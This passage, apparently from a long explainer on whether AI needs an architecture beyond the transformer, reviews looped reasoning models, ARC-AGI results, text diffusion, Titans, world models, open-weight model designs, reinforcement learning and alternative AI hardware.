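The hierarchy therefore contributed very little, and HRM's small lead may be partly due to its greater use of computation. The outer loop mattered much more, mostly because of its effect on training. Even when it ran only one loop at test time, a model trained with up to 16 loops scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. The replacement transformer also ran inside the outer loop, so these results are evidence against the two-module design but not against looping.

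When HRM answers a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and an identification number, not the puzzle's examples. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which number, so it trains on the test puzzles' example pairs, though not on the hidden answers. That is allowed, but HRM can't attempt a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples. When trained only on the test puzzles' examples, it kept three quarters of its score. ARC Prize compares this method to using gradient descent to write a small program for each puzzle into the parameters.

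### The Tiny Recursive Model and better training

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published later in 2025, dropped most of HRM's structure and did better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate vector of working notes. In each cycle, one small network updates the notes six times, using the question and the draft, and then updates the draft once. Each improvement step has three cycles, and TRM runs up to 16 steps. The network has only two layers, but a full run applies them repeatedly, for a total of 16 × 3 × 7 × 2 = 672 layers of computation.

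Like HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model depends on having trained on each puzzle. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), its score fell to zero when researchers replaced each puzzle's correct identification number with a blank or random one. Choosing answers by vote across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised its single-attempt score by almost 11 points.

Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, kept the test puzzles out of TRM's initial training and then trained it briefly on one puzzle at a time. Its best score was 37.5% with initial training on other puzzles and 19.6% without. VARC, a model that treats the grids as images, scored 40.0% with initial training and 35.5% without. Showing TRM about 20 times as many examples per test puzzle typically raised its score by 5 points, the same as the gap between HRM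 and an ordinary transformer in the foundation's tests. These are single runs, but differences in training budget could easily be mistaken for differences in architecture.

The best evidence that looping itself matters comes from Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*. They retrained the best-known looped designs and a network without a loop using the same data and tests, and added their own improved looped model with 13.6 million parameters. In the arithmetic test, the model receives a calculation's numbers and result and has to fill in the missing operators. The row below covers problems with results larger than any in training.

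| Test | No loop (%) | HRM (%) | TRM (%) | Improved loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The difference on Sudoku and mazes is too large to be explained by tuning. This agrees with the theory of looped depth, because solving these puzzles takes many dependent steps and none of the models trained on them could write down intermediate steps. Part of the advantage may come from more computation per answer, since a loop uses each parameter many times. On ARC-AGI-1, the network without a loop already scored fairly close to HRM.

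Changes to training alone made differences just as large. To save memory, researchers often calculate gradients through only some of the loops. Two ways of choosing the same number of loops scored 71.2% and 17.9% on the arithmetic problems with larger results, although the worse choice did slightly better on familiar problems. In another test, calculating the gradient for a large batch in four parts instead of all at once, which should make little difference, cut accuracy from 63% to 38%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues also found that separate slow and fast modules had no consistent advantage over a single shared one, and that a bigger looped block didn't reliably help.

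Simpler training can also change the ranking. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a simplified version of TRM scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. According to the paper, a rival looped model with higher scores used twice as many layer blocks and twice as many passes through the training data.

Ordinary transformers have since overtaken the looped models on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that matched TRM after an hour and a half of training on a single consumer graphics card. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% for a standard transformer with 75 million parameters. Cognizant's researchers gave the network each cell's row and column. They also trained it to predict four tokens ahead instead of one, and this change alone raised the score from 70% to 76%. Both models trained on the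 test puzzles' examples, as HRM and TRM did. A high ARC-AGI-1 score from a small model is therefore not a sign of a new kind of reasoning.

### Pathway's BDH-CQ

In August 2026 the AI company Pathway presented BDH-CQ as a step beyond the transformer. It builds on the company's 2025 Dragon Hatchling (BDH) design, which uses linear attention over many artificial neurons, few of which are active at once. BDH-CQ reads a puzzle's examples one after another and stores information from them in a recurrent memory. It then uses that memory to refine a separate set of vectors over several loops, and converts only the final result into a grid.

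BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters and solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%. It scored lower than TRM, but its task was harder. It didn't train on examples from the test puzzles, and its parameters stay fixed while it solves them, so it has to work out each rule from the examples it reads.

Pathway's main claim is that BDH-CQ costs less to run. It needs about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on one Nvidia H200 chip, or $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored 34.2% at $0.040 per puzzle. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which leaves it about 11 times as expensive as BDH-CQ.

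This ratio compares the rent for a chip with a retail price, which also has to cover idle capacity, development and profit. BDH-CQ's standard setting also solved 118 puzzles, and Engdahl and colleagues put its cost at $0.00265 per puzzle, a threefold advantage over Luna. Luna is a general language model that can also write letters and computer programs, while BDH-CQ solves grid puzzles. Vakde's transformer is a closer match in scope. It solved 44% of 400 puzzles for 67 cents including training, or about $0.0017 per puzzle, though it had trained on those puzzles' examples.

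No comparison shows what the architecture contributed. Pathway didn't report training a transformer on the same data, which included private puzzles and large collections of artificially generated ones. It also keeps the exact update rules secret. Two of the paper's co-authors, from Bielik AI and New York University, reproduced the score without access to the model's parameters, in what the paper calls an independent audit. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, Łukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, also replicated the result and said it shows that "model architecture, not just scale" can drive the next leap. His replication is good evidence that the score is real, but not that the architecture caused it, because a good training set could have produced the same score in another network.

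Engdahl and colleagues' own tests are more informative about how well the model learns rules. In one task, it had to list the colours of bars from shortest to tallest, after seeing examples with two to four bars. BDH-CQ was almost perfect with up to five bars but got only 8 of 24 right with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a follow-up test, adding one example with eight bars raised the score at that length from 0 to 13 out of 24. This suggests the model had partly learned a procedure for short lists rather than the general rule. It also swapped two colours correctly in only 26 of 72 small patterns, and never when it had to move the pattern as well. More loops did raise its ARC-AGI-1 score, from 21% on the lowest setting to 29.5% on the highest.

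Pathway reports that early experiments with models of 1 billion to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like the transformer's. If so, the design would scale well, though not necessarily with a better scaling exponent than the transformer's.

### The current ARC-AGI records

Large language models are far ahead of all these small solvers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the July 2026 scores of Claude Opus 5, which matched the best earlier results on both of the older tests:

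| System | Design | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, hidden puzzles | Looped | 27 million | 32 | 2 |
| TRM | Looped | 7 million | 45 | 8 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | Looped | 13.6 million | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| Cognizant | Ordinary transformer | 75 million | 76 | 17 |
| BDH-CQ | Recurrent and looped | 150 million | 29.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Large language model | Undisclosed | 97.5 | 90.4 |

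According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model won the 2026 ARC Prize competition, whose entries must run offline, with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. The previous year's winner scored 24%. A 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.7% on the public leaderboard, so small models are improving quickly too.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the solver into small games without telling it the rules or the goal. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the test software also preserved its earlier reasoning. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with notes alone and 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest notes-only score, 81.2%. Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning raised its score by 37 points without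 changing the network, a larger gap than most of the differences that people have attributed to architecture.

These records show that progress on these tests didn't require a looped or brain-inspired design, but they don't prove that transformers reason as people do. Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2% in July, but it improved much less on a private set of similar games, and The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible reasons for the jump. The small models are notable mainly for what they can do with few parameters and little money.

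### Text diffusion

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills it in over several rounds, in any order. To train one, a program picks a fraction $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token of a text with probability $t$, and asks the network to restore the hidden ones. The training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

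averaged over texts and values of $t$. The network is usually a transformer without the mask that hides later tokens, so text diffusion mainly changes how the model trains and writes, and leaves the architecture largely as it was.

The clearest benefit is speed, because the model can fill in many tokens per round. The start-up Inception Labs reported in 2025 that its Mercury Coder Mini generated 1,109 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from the same year, was about as good at programming as the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, but scored 40% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 57% for Flash-Lite.

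Diffusion models do well at puzzles that are awkward to solve from left to right. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2024), Jiacheng Ye and colleagues reported that a small diffusion model scored 100% on Sudoku, while an ordinary model scored 20.7%. The first empty square in a Sudoku is often not the easiest to fill, and the diffusion model can start elsewhere. The ordinary model had to fill the squares in order and couldn't write out any working, so this result has the same limitation as the looped models' success.

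Diffusion models learn less efficiently from fresh text. *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that they needed about 16 times as much compute as ordinary autoregressive models to reach the same loss, though the scaling exponents were similar. But diffusion models can learn more from repeated text. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) found that autoregressive models gained little after about four passes through the same data, while diffusion models kept improving for up to about 100. That could become valuable if the supply of new text limits developers before the supply of chips does.

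Nie and colleagues later trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, and found it broadly competitive with Llama 3 of the same size. By the end of 2025, LLaDA 2.0 had reached 100 billion parameters. Its developers made it by converting an ordinary language model, so its abilities don't show what a diffusion model trained from scratch would have learned.

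### Titans and nested learning

Language models normally stop changing once training ends. In *Titans* (2024), Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed a model that keeps updating its long-term memory, a small neural network, as it reads. For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, measures the memory's error in predicting the value from the key, and changes the memory's parameters to reduce that error. Surprising tokens therefore change the memory most.

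This is closer to the recurrent layers in hybrids than it may seem. If the memory is just a matrix $M$ and the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert M k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, its gradient is $(Mk_t - v_t)k_t^T$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\beta_t$ gives

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \beta_t\,(M_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^T = M_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^T\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^T$$

which is the DeltaNet update. When DeltaNet changes the price of an apple from 3 to 4, it is already learning from an error in this sense. Titans extends the idea by using a network with several layers as the memory, carrying some of each change over to the next token, and letting old contents fade.

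The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. They could find facts in texts of more than 2 million tokens. On BABILong, a test that requires combining facts scattered through a long text, a small Titans model outscored GPT-4. The researchers had fine-tuned the Titans model for the test, but GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned for it, so the result partly reflects task-specific data.

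*Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) generalised the approach. Its model, Hope, has several memories that update at different rates, some every few tokens and others much more rarely, so that new information doesn't have to overwrite old. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Hope averaged about 57% on standard language tests, compared with about 52% for a transformer and just under 57% for Titans. The comparison was reasonably well matched, but many recurrent designs look good at this size. The tests also measure how well the models predict and answer after training. They don't measure the more interesting promise, which is that a model could learn from months of use without forgetting what it knew.

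### World models that predict in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for models that predict what will happen in the world instead of which word comes next. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns a video into vectors, and a second network predicts the vectors of a hidden part from those of the visible part. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. However, the encoder could learn to produce the same vector for everything, and the predictions would then be accurate but useless. To prevent this, researchers can compute the target vectors with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that receives no gradient.

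Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to more than a million hours of video, with an encoder of about a billion parameters. The researchers then used 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to train a predictor of how an action would change the scene. The robot plans by testing many possible actions in the predictor and choosing the one that should bring the scene's vectors closest to those of a picture of the goal. It succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new laboratories. Planning each action took 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generates video frames.

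V-JEPA 2's encoder is a transformer, so the results are mainly evidence for a different training objective. To answer questions in language, V-JEPA 2 still relied on an ordinary language model attached to the encoder. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) tested the objective more directly by training a model to predict a vector representing a text's meaning instead of the text's individual tokens. Given the same image encoder and training data, this model outperformed one trained to predict tokens, with half as many trainable parameters. The complete model had 1.6 billion parameters and was tested on describing and classifying images and video.

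## What deployed systems and the chips they run on show

The designs of large models provide evidence that small experiments can't, because developers have good reason to choose an architecture carefully before spending a fortune on one training run. The designs also reflect the chips that developers can buy, which run some calculations hundreds of times more efficiently than others. Most published designs are still recognisably transformers, but very few of the newest use full attention in every layer. Meanwhile, AI's abilities have grown enormously, mainly through larger training runs and reinforcement learning, as far as outsiders can tell.

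### The architectures of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and examine its architecture. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka notes that DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Llama 4 (2025) still closely resemble GPT-2 (2019). The resemblance has since weakened. Of the 37 entries in his *LLM Architecture Gallery* dated between August and late November 2026, twelve contain state space or linear attention layers, and only two use full attention in every layer. Most of the others use sparse attention, either with sliding windows in some layers or with tokens chosen by content. These proportions are a rough guide, because the gallery is one researcher's selection and several entries are variants of the same model.

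Thirty of the 37 are mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single small network that follows attention with many, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, the router picks 16 of 896. Each token therefore uses only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, which cuts the compute per token to about a 27th of what using all of them would take.

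The table lists some of the gallery's models. The last column gives the memory that keys and values take up per token, in kibibytes (1,024 bytes). The same number is roughly the gigabytes needed for a million tokens, if the model can handle a text that long.

| Model | Parameters | Layers that mix information between tokens | Memory per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 30 billion | 64 full attention | 256 |
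| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 48 gated DeltaNet, 16 full attention | 64 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 48 Mamba-2, 12 full attention | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 61 compressed attention | 9.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA, 24 full attention | 27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 69 KDA, 24 sparse attention | 33 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, has no full attention layers. Moonshot converted the 24 in Kimi K3 to sparse attention, in which each token draws on at most 2,048 others. To choose those 2,048, a small auxiliary calculation still compares each token with all the earlier ones. This calculation is quadratic but takes much less compute than full attention. Whether to call the result a transformer is a matter of taste, but it still keeps a vector for every token, alternates mixing layers with conventional networks, and learns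 by predicting the next token.

According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026), K3 is essentially Kimi Linear, the 48-billion-parameter hybrid of 2025, scaled up almost sixty times. K3 is good evidence that hybrids keep working at that size, but not that they work better than transformers, because nobody has published a transformer of the same size with the same training.

Most of K3's changes save time or memory when the model runs. Raschka identifies one exception, a change to how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total. LeMagIT's *Kimi K3* reports Moonshot's explanation that in a very large model this dilutes each layer's contribution, especially in the early layers. K3 instead uses a form of attention to weight the outputs of earlier groups of layers. This adds about 4% to the cost of training, and in Moonshot's experiments it matched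 the usual method with 20% less compute. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that the architecture as a whole gives 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. "Intelligence" is vague, but a saving of that size would exceed what Ai2 measured for its hybrid and equal about eight months of growth in compute. It would be well below the lowest estimate for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

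Released models have also begun to use looped designs. GLM-5.4, released in November 2026 with about 750 billion parameters, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token passes through 106. Inkling 2 Mini, released the same month, runs a block of 12 layers three times. Their developers evidently think extra depth is worth the extra computation, at least in the middle of the network.

### IBM's return to the plain transformer

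IBM went in the opposite direction, from mostly state space layers to full attention. More than two thirds of the layers in its Granite 4.0 models, released in October 2025, were state space layers, and Kate Soule of IBM put the memory savings at up to 70%. VentureBeat reported that the company also released a small attention-only version for platforms that weren't yet optimised for Mamba. Six months later, IBM released Granite 4.1, whose language models use full attention in every layer.

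IBM reported that its new Granite models matched or beat larger, older ones both when it added state space layers and when it removed them. A Granite 4.0 hybrid with 3 billion parameters outperformed an earlier transformer with 8 billion. Then the 8-billion-parameter transformer in Granite 4.1 matched or beat a Granite 4.0 hybrid with 32 billion, of which 9 billion were active per token. Because these gains followed opposite changes in architecture, better training is the likelier cause. IBM credits carefully chosen data and several stages of reinforcement learning for Granite 4.1's performance, and it describes the simpler design as easier to adapt to particular uses. It hasn't said why it dropped the state space layers.

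### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish very little about how they build their best models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises the 14-page model card for Google's model of that name, and mentions the training software and Google's own chips, called TPUs, but not the network's design. Google's open-weight models offer an indirect hint. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a family with up to 31 billion parameters, and Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, finds its basic transformer block still recognisable. But a company could easily keep a better design for the models it sells.

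The gap between open and closed models limits how large a secret advantage could be. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Llama 3.1 405B, a plain transformer with neither experts nor recurrent layers, was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, so the lag hasn't obviously depended on the architecture.

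At the earlier rate of 4.1-fold a year, compute grows only 1.4-fold in 93 days. If a closed laboratory had a design that needed a tenth of the compute, its models should be more than 93 days ahead, particularly since it probably has more chips. However, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a much wider gap on a different index, 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and suggests that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. Compute would grow 2.9-fold in that time.

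Distillation complicates the comparison, because open-weight developers can copy some of the benefits of an architecture they have never seen by training on closed models' answers. The Decoder suggests that K3's weak results in cybersecurity and mathematics may be signs of distillation. The scores also exclude unreleased models. A secret leap as large as the transformer's looks unlikely on this evidence, but outsiders can't rule it out.

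### How reinforcement learning teaches reasoning

The largest known change since 2024 has been the use of reinforcement learning to improve chains of thought. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and IBM used for Granite 4.1, according to IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs*.

The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program gives each solution a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program then calculates how much better or worse each solution did than the others:

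$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes every token in that solution more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative, with a limit on how far one update can go. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Steps such as checking a result become more common if solutions that contain them succeed more often, so nobody has to show the model which steps to write.

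If all eight attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on a pre-trained model that already succeeds occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence of this. Given many attempts per problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. In those experiments, at least, reinforcement learning mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do.

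In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek reports applying reinforcement learning to the pre-trained version of its V3 model without first showing it worked solutions. Accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The network's layers and number of parameters stayed the same, so the architecture can't account for any of the difference.

A chain of thought also gives the network far more depth. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, but when it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, each of which can depend on the one before, it applies up to 930,000 layers in succession. In theory, this extra computation lets a transformer overcome the limits of a single pass.

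### What AI has learned to do since 2024

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has a top tier of problems that were meant to be hard for research mathematicians. When Epoch launched this Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was around an hour in March 2025. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder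 tasks with checkable answers.

AI has also solved problems that mathematicians could not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted later that month. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, and a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 followed in November.

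No laboratory has announced that it replaced the transformer to achieve any of these results. Anyone who argued that original mathematics would need a new architecture now has to suppose either that these laboratories changed theirs secretly or that the results don't involve real reasoning. The second position is hard to defend when a model has proved something that experts had failed to prove for decades. Some other ability may still need a new architecture, but arguing this requires evidence about that ability, not just a general belief that transformers don't reason.

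A better design than the transformer might have reached the same results sooner or at lower cost. The LSTM offers some support for this, because Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it would need hundreds of times the transformer's compute at large scale. Few developers could have afforded LSTMs pre-trained well enough for reinforcement learning to work, so without the transformer, reasoning models would probably have arrived much later. Chains of thought are also expensive, and a design that needed fewer written steps could save a lot of money. These arguments about speed and cost give no reason to expect a successor to reason in a way that transformers can't, and we can't tell from the transformer's record how much sooner another design would have achieved the same results.

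### The hardware lottery

An architecture's success also depends on how well it suits the available chips. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it fits existing hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them too slowly to show their value. In 2012 a Google team trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores in 1,000 machines. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics processors.

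Graphics processors do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes, so to keep it busy a program must do about 295 operations for each byte. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes about $2n^3$ operations. Reading both and writing the result moves $3n^2$ numbers of two bytes each, which gives

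$$\frac{2n^3}{6n^2} = \frac{n}{3}$$

operations per byte. The chip can therefore work at full speed once $n$ is about 900, which is small for a language model. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector takes $2n^2$ operations on $2n^2$ bytes, or one operation per byte, and uses about 0.3% of the chip's capacity.

During training, a transformer processes thousands of tokens with each weight matrix at once, so nearly all of its work is matrix-matrix multiplication, which the chips do efficiently. An LSTM can also use matrix-matrix multiplication if it processes several hundred texts in parallel, but it still has to process the tokens of each text in order.

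When a model generates text, a server can read the parameters once and use them for many users, but it has to read each user's keys and values separately. With a text of 100,000 tokens, the 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 has to read about 26 gigabytes of keys and values for each new token, which would take an H100 almost 8 milliseconds. Kimi K3 would need less than one millisecond. Reinforcement learning and long agent tasks involve generating huge amounts of text, so developers now have a reason to use less attention on the same chips that made it attractive in 2017.

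### How much the chips delay better designs

Designers of new layers spend much of their effort making them fit these chips. Mamba's update didn't use the H100's fast matrix units well. In *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), Tri Dao and Albert Gu introduced Mamba-2, which replaced the separate fading factors for the memory's entries with a single shared one. This made the layer less flexible, but it let them write most of the calculation as matrix products, and the core layer ran two to eight times as fast. LatentMoE, the Nvidia design that Moonshot adapted for Kimi K3, likewise compresses each token's vector before the experts process it, so that the chips move less data.

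DeltaNet is a good example of how long a mismatch between an algorithm and the chips it runs on can delay an idea. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed its update rule for language models in 2021, but their program had to process tokens in sequence. In 2024 Songlin Yang and colleagues found a way to rewrite the rule as matrix products over blocks of tokens. According to *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025), Alibaba used a gated version in its Qwen3-Next model the following year, with attention in one of every four layers. By July 2026 a close relative was running in Kimi K3. The chips had delayed the idea by about three years, and better mathematics and software ended the delay without a new kind of chip.

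Part of this filter would exist on any hardware. Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated in *Computing's energy problem* (2014) that fetching a number from main memory took over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. A design that reuses each number many times would therefore have an advantage on almost any large computer, and so would a design that runs many calculations at once. A network that had to do a billion small steps in strict order would be slow to train on any chip engineers know how to make. If such a network would be excellent after enough training, missing out on it is a real loss, but not one caused by which chips happened to be available.

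The bias toward large, dense matrix products is more accidental. A network in which only a few scattered connections are active at a time might need far fewer operations but still run more slowly on a graphics processor, because the numbers it needs are spread around the memory. Researchers can't easily tell whether such designs are bad or just poorly suited to current chips, since nobody can afford to train them at a size where an advantage would appear. IBM's attention-only Granite 4.0 and MiniMax's trouble with linear attention show that software adds to the problem.

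### Chips that run only transformers

Some companies have gone further and built the architecture into the chip. In June 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only transformers. Etched said that a server with eight of them would generate more than 500,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but conceded that Sohu couldn't run LSTMs or other recurrent networks. Giving up flexibility let the designers use more of the chip for arithmetic. Another start-up, Taalas, built the parameters of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model into the chip's circuits. In early 2026 it reported about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user, but its customers can't load a different model when a better one appears.

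If chips like these dominated, a new architecture would have to be much better than the transformer just to compete with it. The newer open-weight models suggest how risky it is to design chips for one architecture. A chip designed around ordinary attention in every layer would have suited only two of the 37 models in Raschka's gallery without changes. The risk is smaller for chips that run finished models than it would be for chips meant for training, because owners can keep using an old model for years.

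The infrastructure that large technology companies have committed to fund could also run models that don't use attention. In October 2026 The Next Web reported Bloomberg's estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total includes buildings, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. A data centre could serve any architecture, and graphics processors and TPUs can run recurrent layers as well as attention. Spending on this scale does favour designs that consist mostly of matrix products, but it also makes even a modest saving in compute worth billions of dollars, which gives developers a strong reason to keep looking for one.

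### Computing with other physics

Several groups are building AI hardware that works quite differently from a graphics processor. If one of these devices became practical, it could change which architectures run efficiently, and perhaps make it possible to train a network that nobody can train today.

Analog in-memory computing avoids fetching parameters by doing the arithmetic where they are stored. Each parameter is stored as the conductance of a memory cell. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire, so a grid of cells multiplies a matrix by a vector in one step. In *An analog-AI chip for speech recognition and transcription* (2023), Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM described a chip with 35 million such cells that did up to 12.4 trillion operations a second per watt, about four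 times the H100's peak efficiency with 8-bit numbers. Their largest test used five chips for a speech recognition network with 45 million parameters. Kimi K3 has some 62,000 times as many. The network was mostly made of LSTM layers, which suit this hardware better than attention does, because attention keeps creating new keys and values and the cells are slow to rewrite.

Nathan Leroux and colleagues proposed a different kind of cell for that purpose in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (2025). They estimate it could cut attention's energy use by a factor of up to 10,000. The estimate comes from simulated circuits and leaves out the rest of the network, so the saving for a complete model would be far smaller.

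Photonic chips multiply by changing the brightness or timing of light waves. The company Lightmatter published one of the most complete demonstrations in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025). Its processor ran standard networks for images, text and Atari games almost as accurately as ordinary chips. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100 at its peak. The multiplication itself uses little energy, but the processor doesn't yet save power overall because it has to convert numbers into light and back, and it still needs conventional chips for memory and control.

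Neuromorphic chips borrow ideas from the brain, such as placing memory beside the arithmetic and working only when a signal arrives. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Intel's Loihi 2 chip and reported up to three times the speed of a transformer on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. They had to use a recurrent network without ordinary matrix multiplication, so both the chip and the architecture differed from the baseline. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that uses some of the same ideas, showed a larger measured gain in 2024. Sixteen NorthPole chips ran a 3-billion-parameter transformer at under a millisecond per token, with about 73 times the energy efficiency of the fastest graphics processor in the comparison. All the parameters have to fit in the chips' own memory, so at the same ratio of chips to parameters, Kimi K3 would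 need about 15,000 chips.

Thermodynamic computers use random electrical noise, which other chips try to suppress, to draw samples from probability distributions. Denis Melanson and colleagues at Normal Computing built one from eight connected circuits and used it to invert small matrices. The start-up Extropic projected in 2025 that future devices based on its design could generate simple images of clothing with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics processor uses, but this is a very easy task.

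Almost all of these results concern models that have already been trained. Training is harder, particularly for analog devices. Each step may change a parameter by less than a thousandth of its value, and a cell with 200 distinguishable levels can't record a change that small. Engineers can keep exact digital copies of the parameters and update the cells occasionally, but then the chip has to move data around again. Sunil Pai and colleagues trained a photonic network largely on the chip itself in 2023, but it had only four inputs. One Lightmatter processor would take about 48,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak could finish it in a month.

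## The human brain as evidence for a far better design

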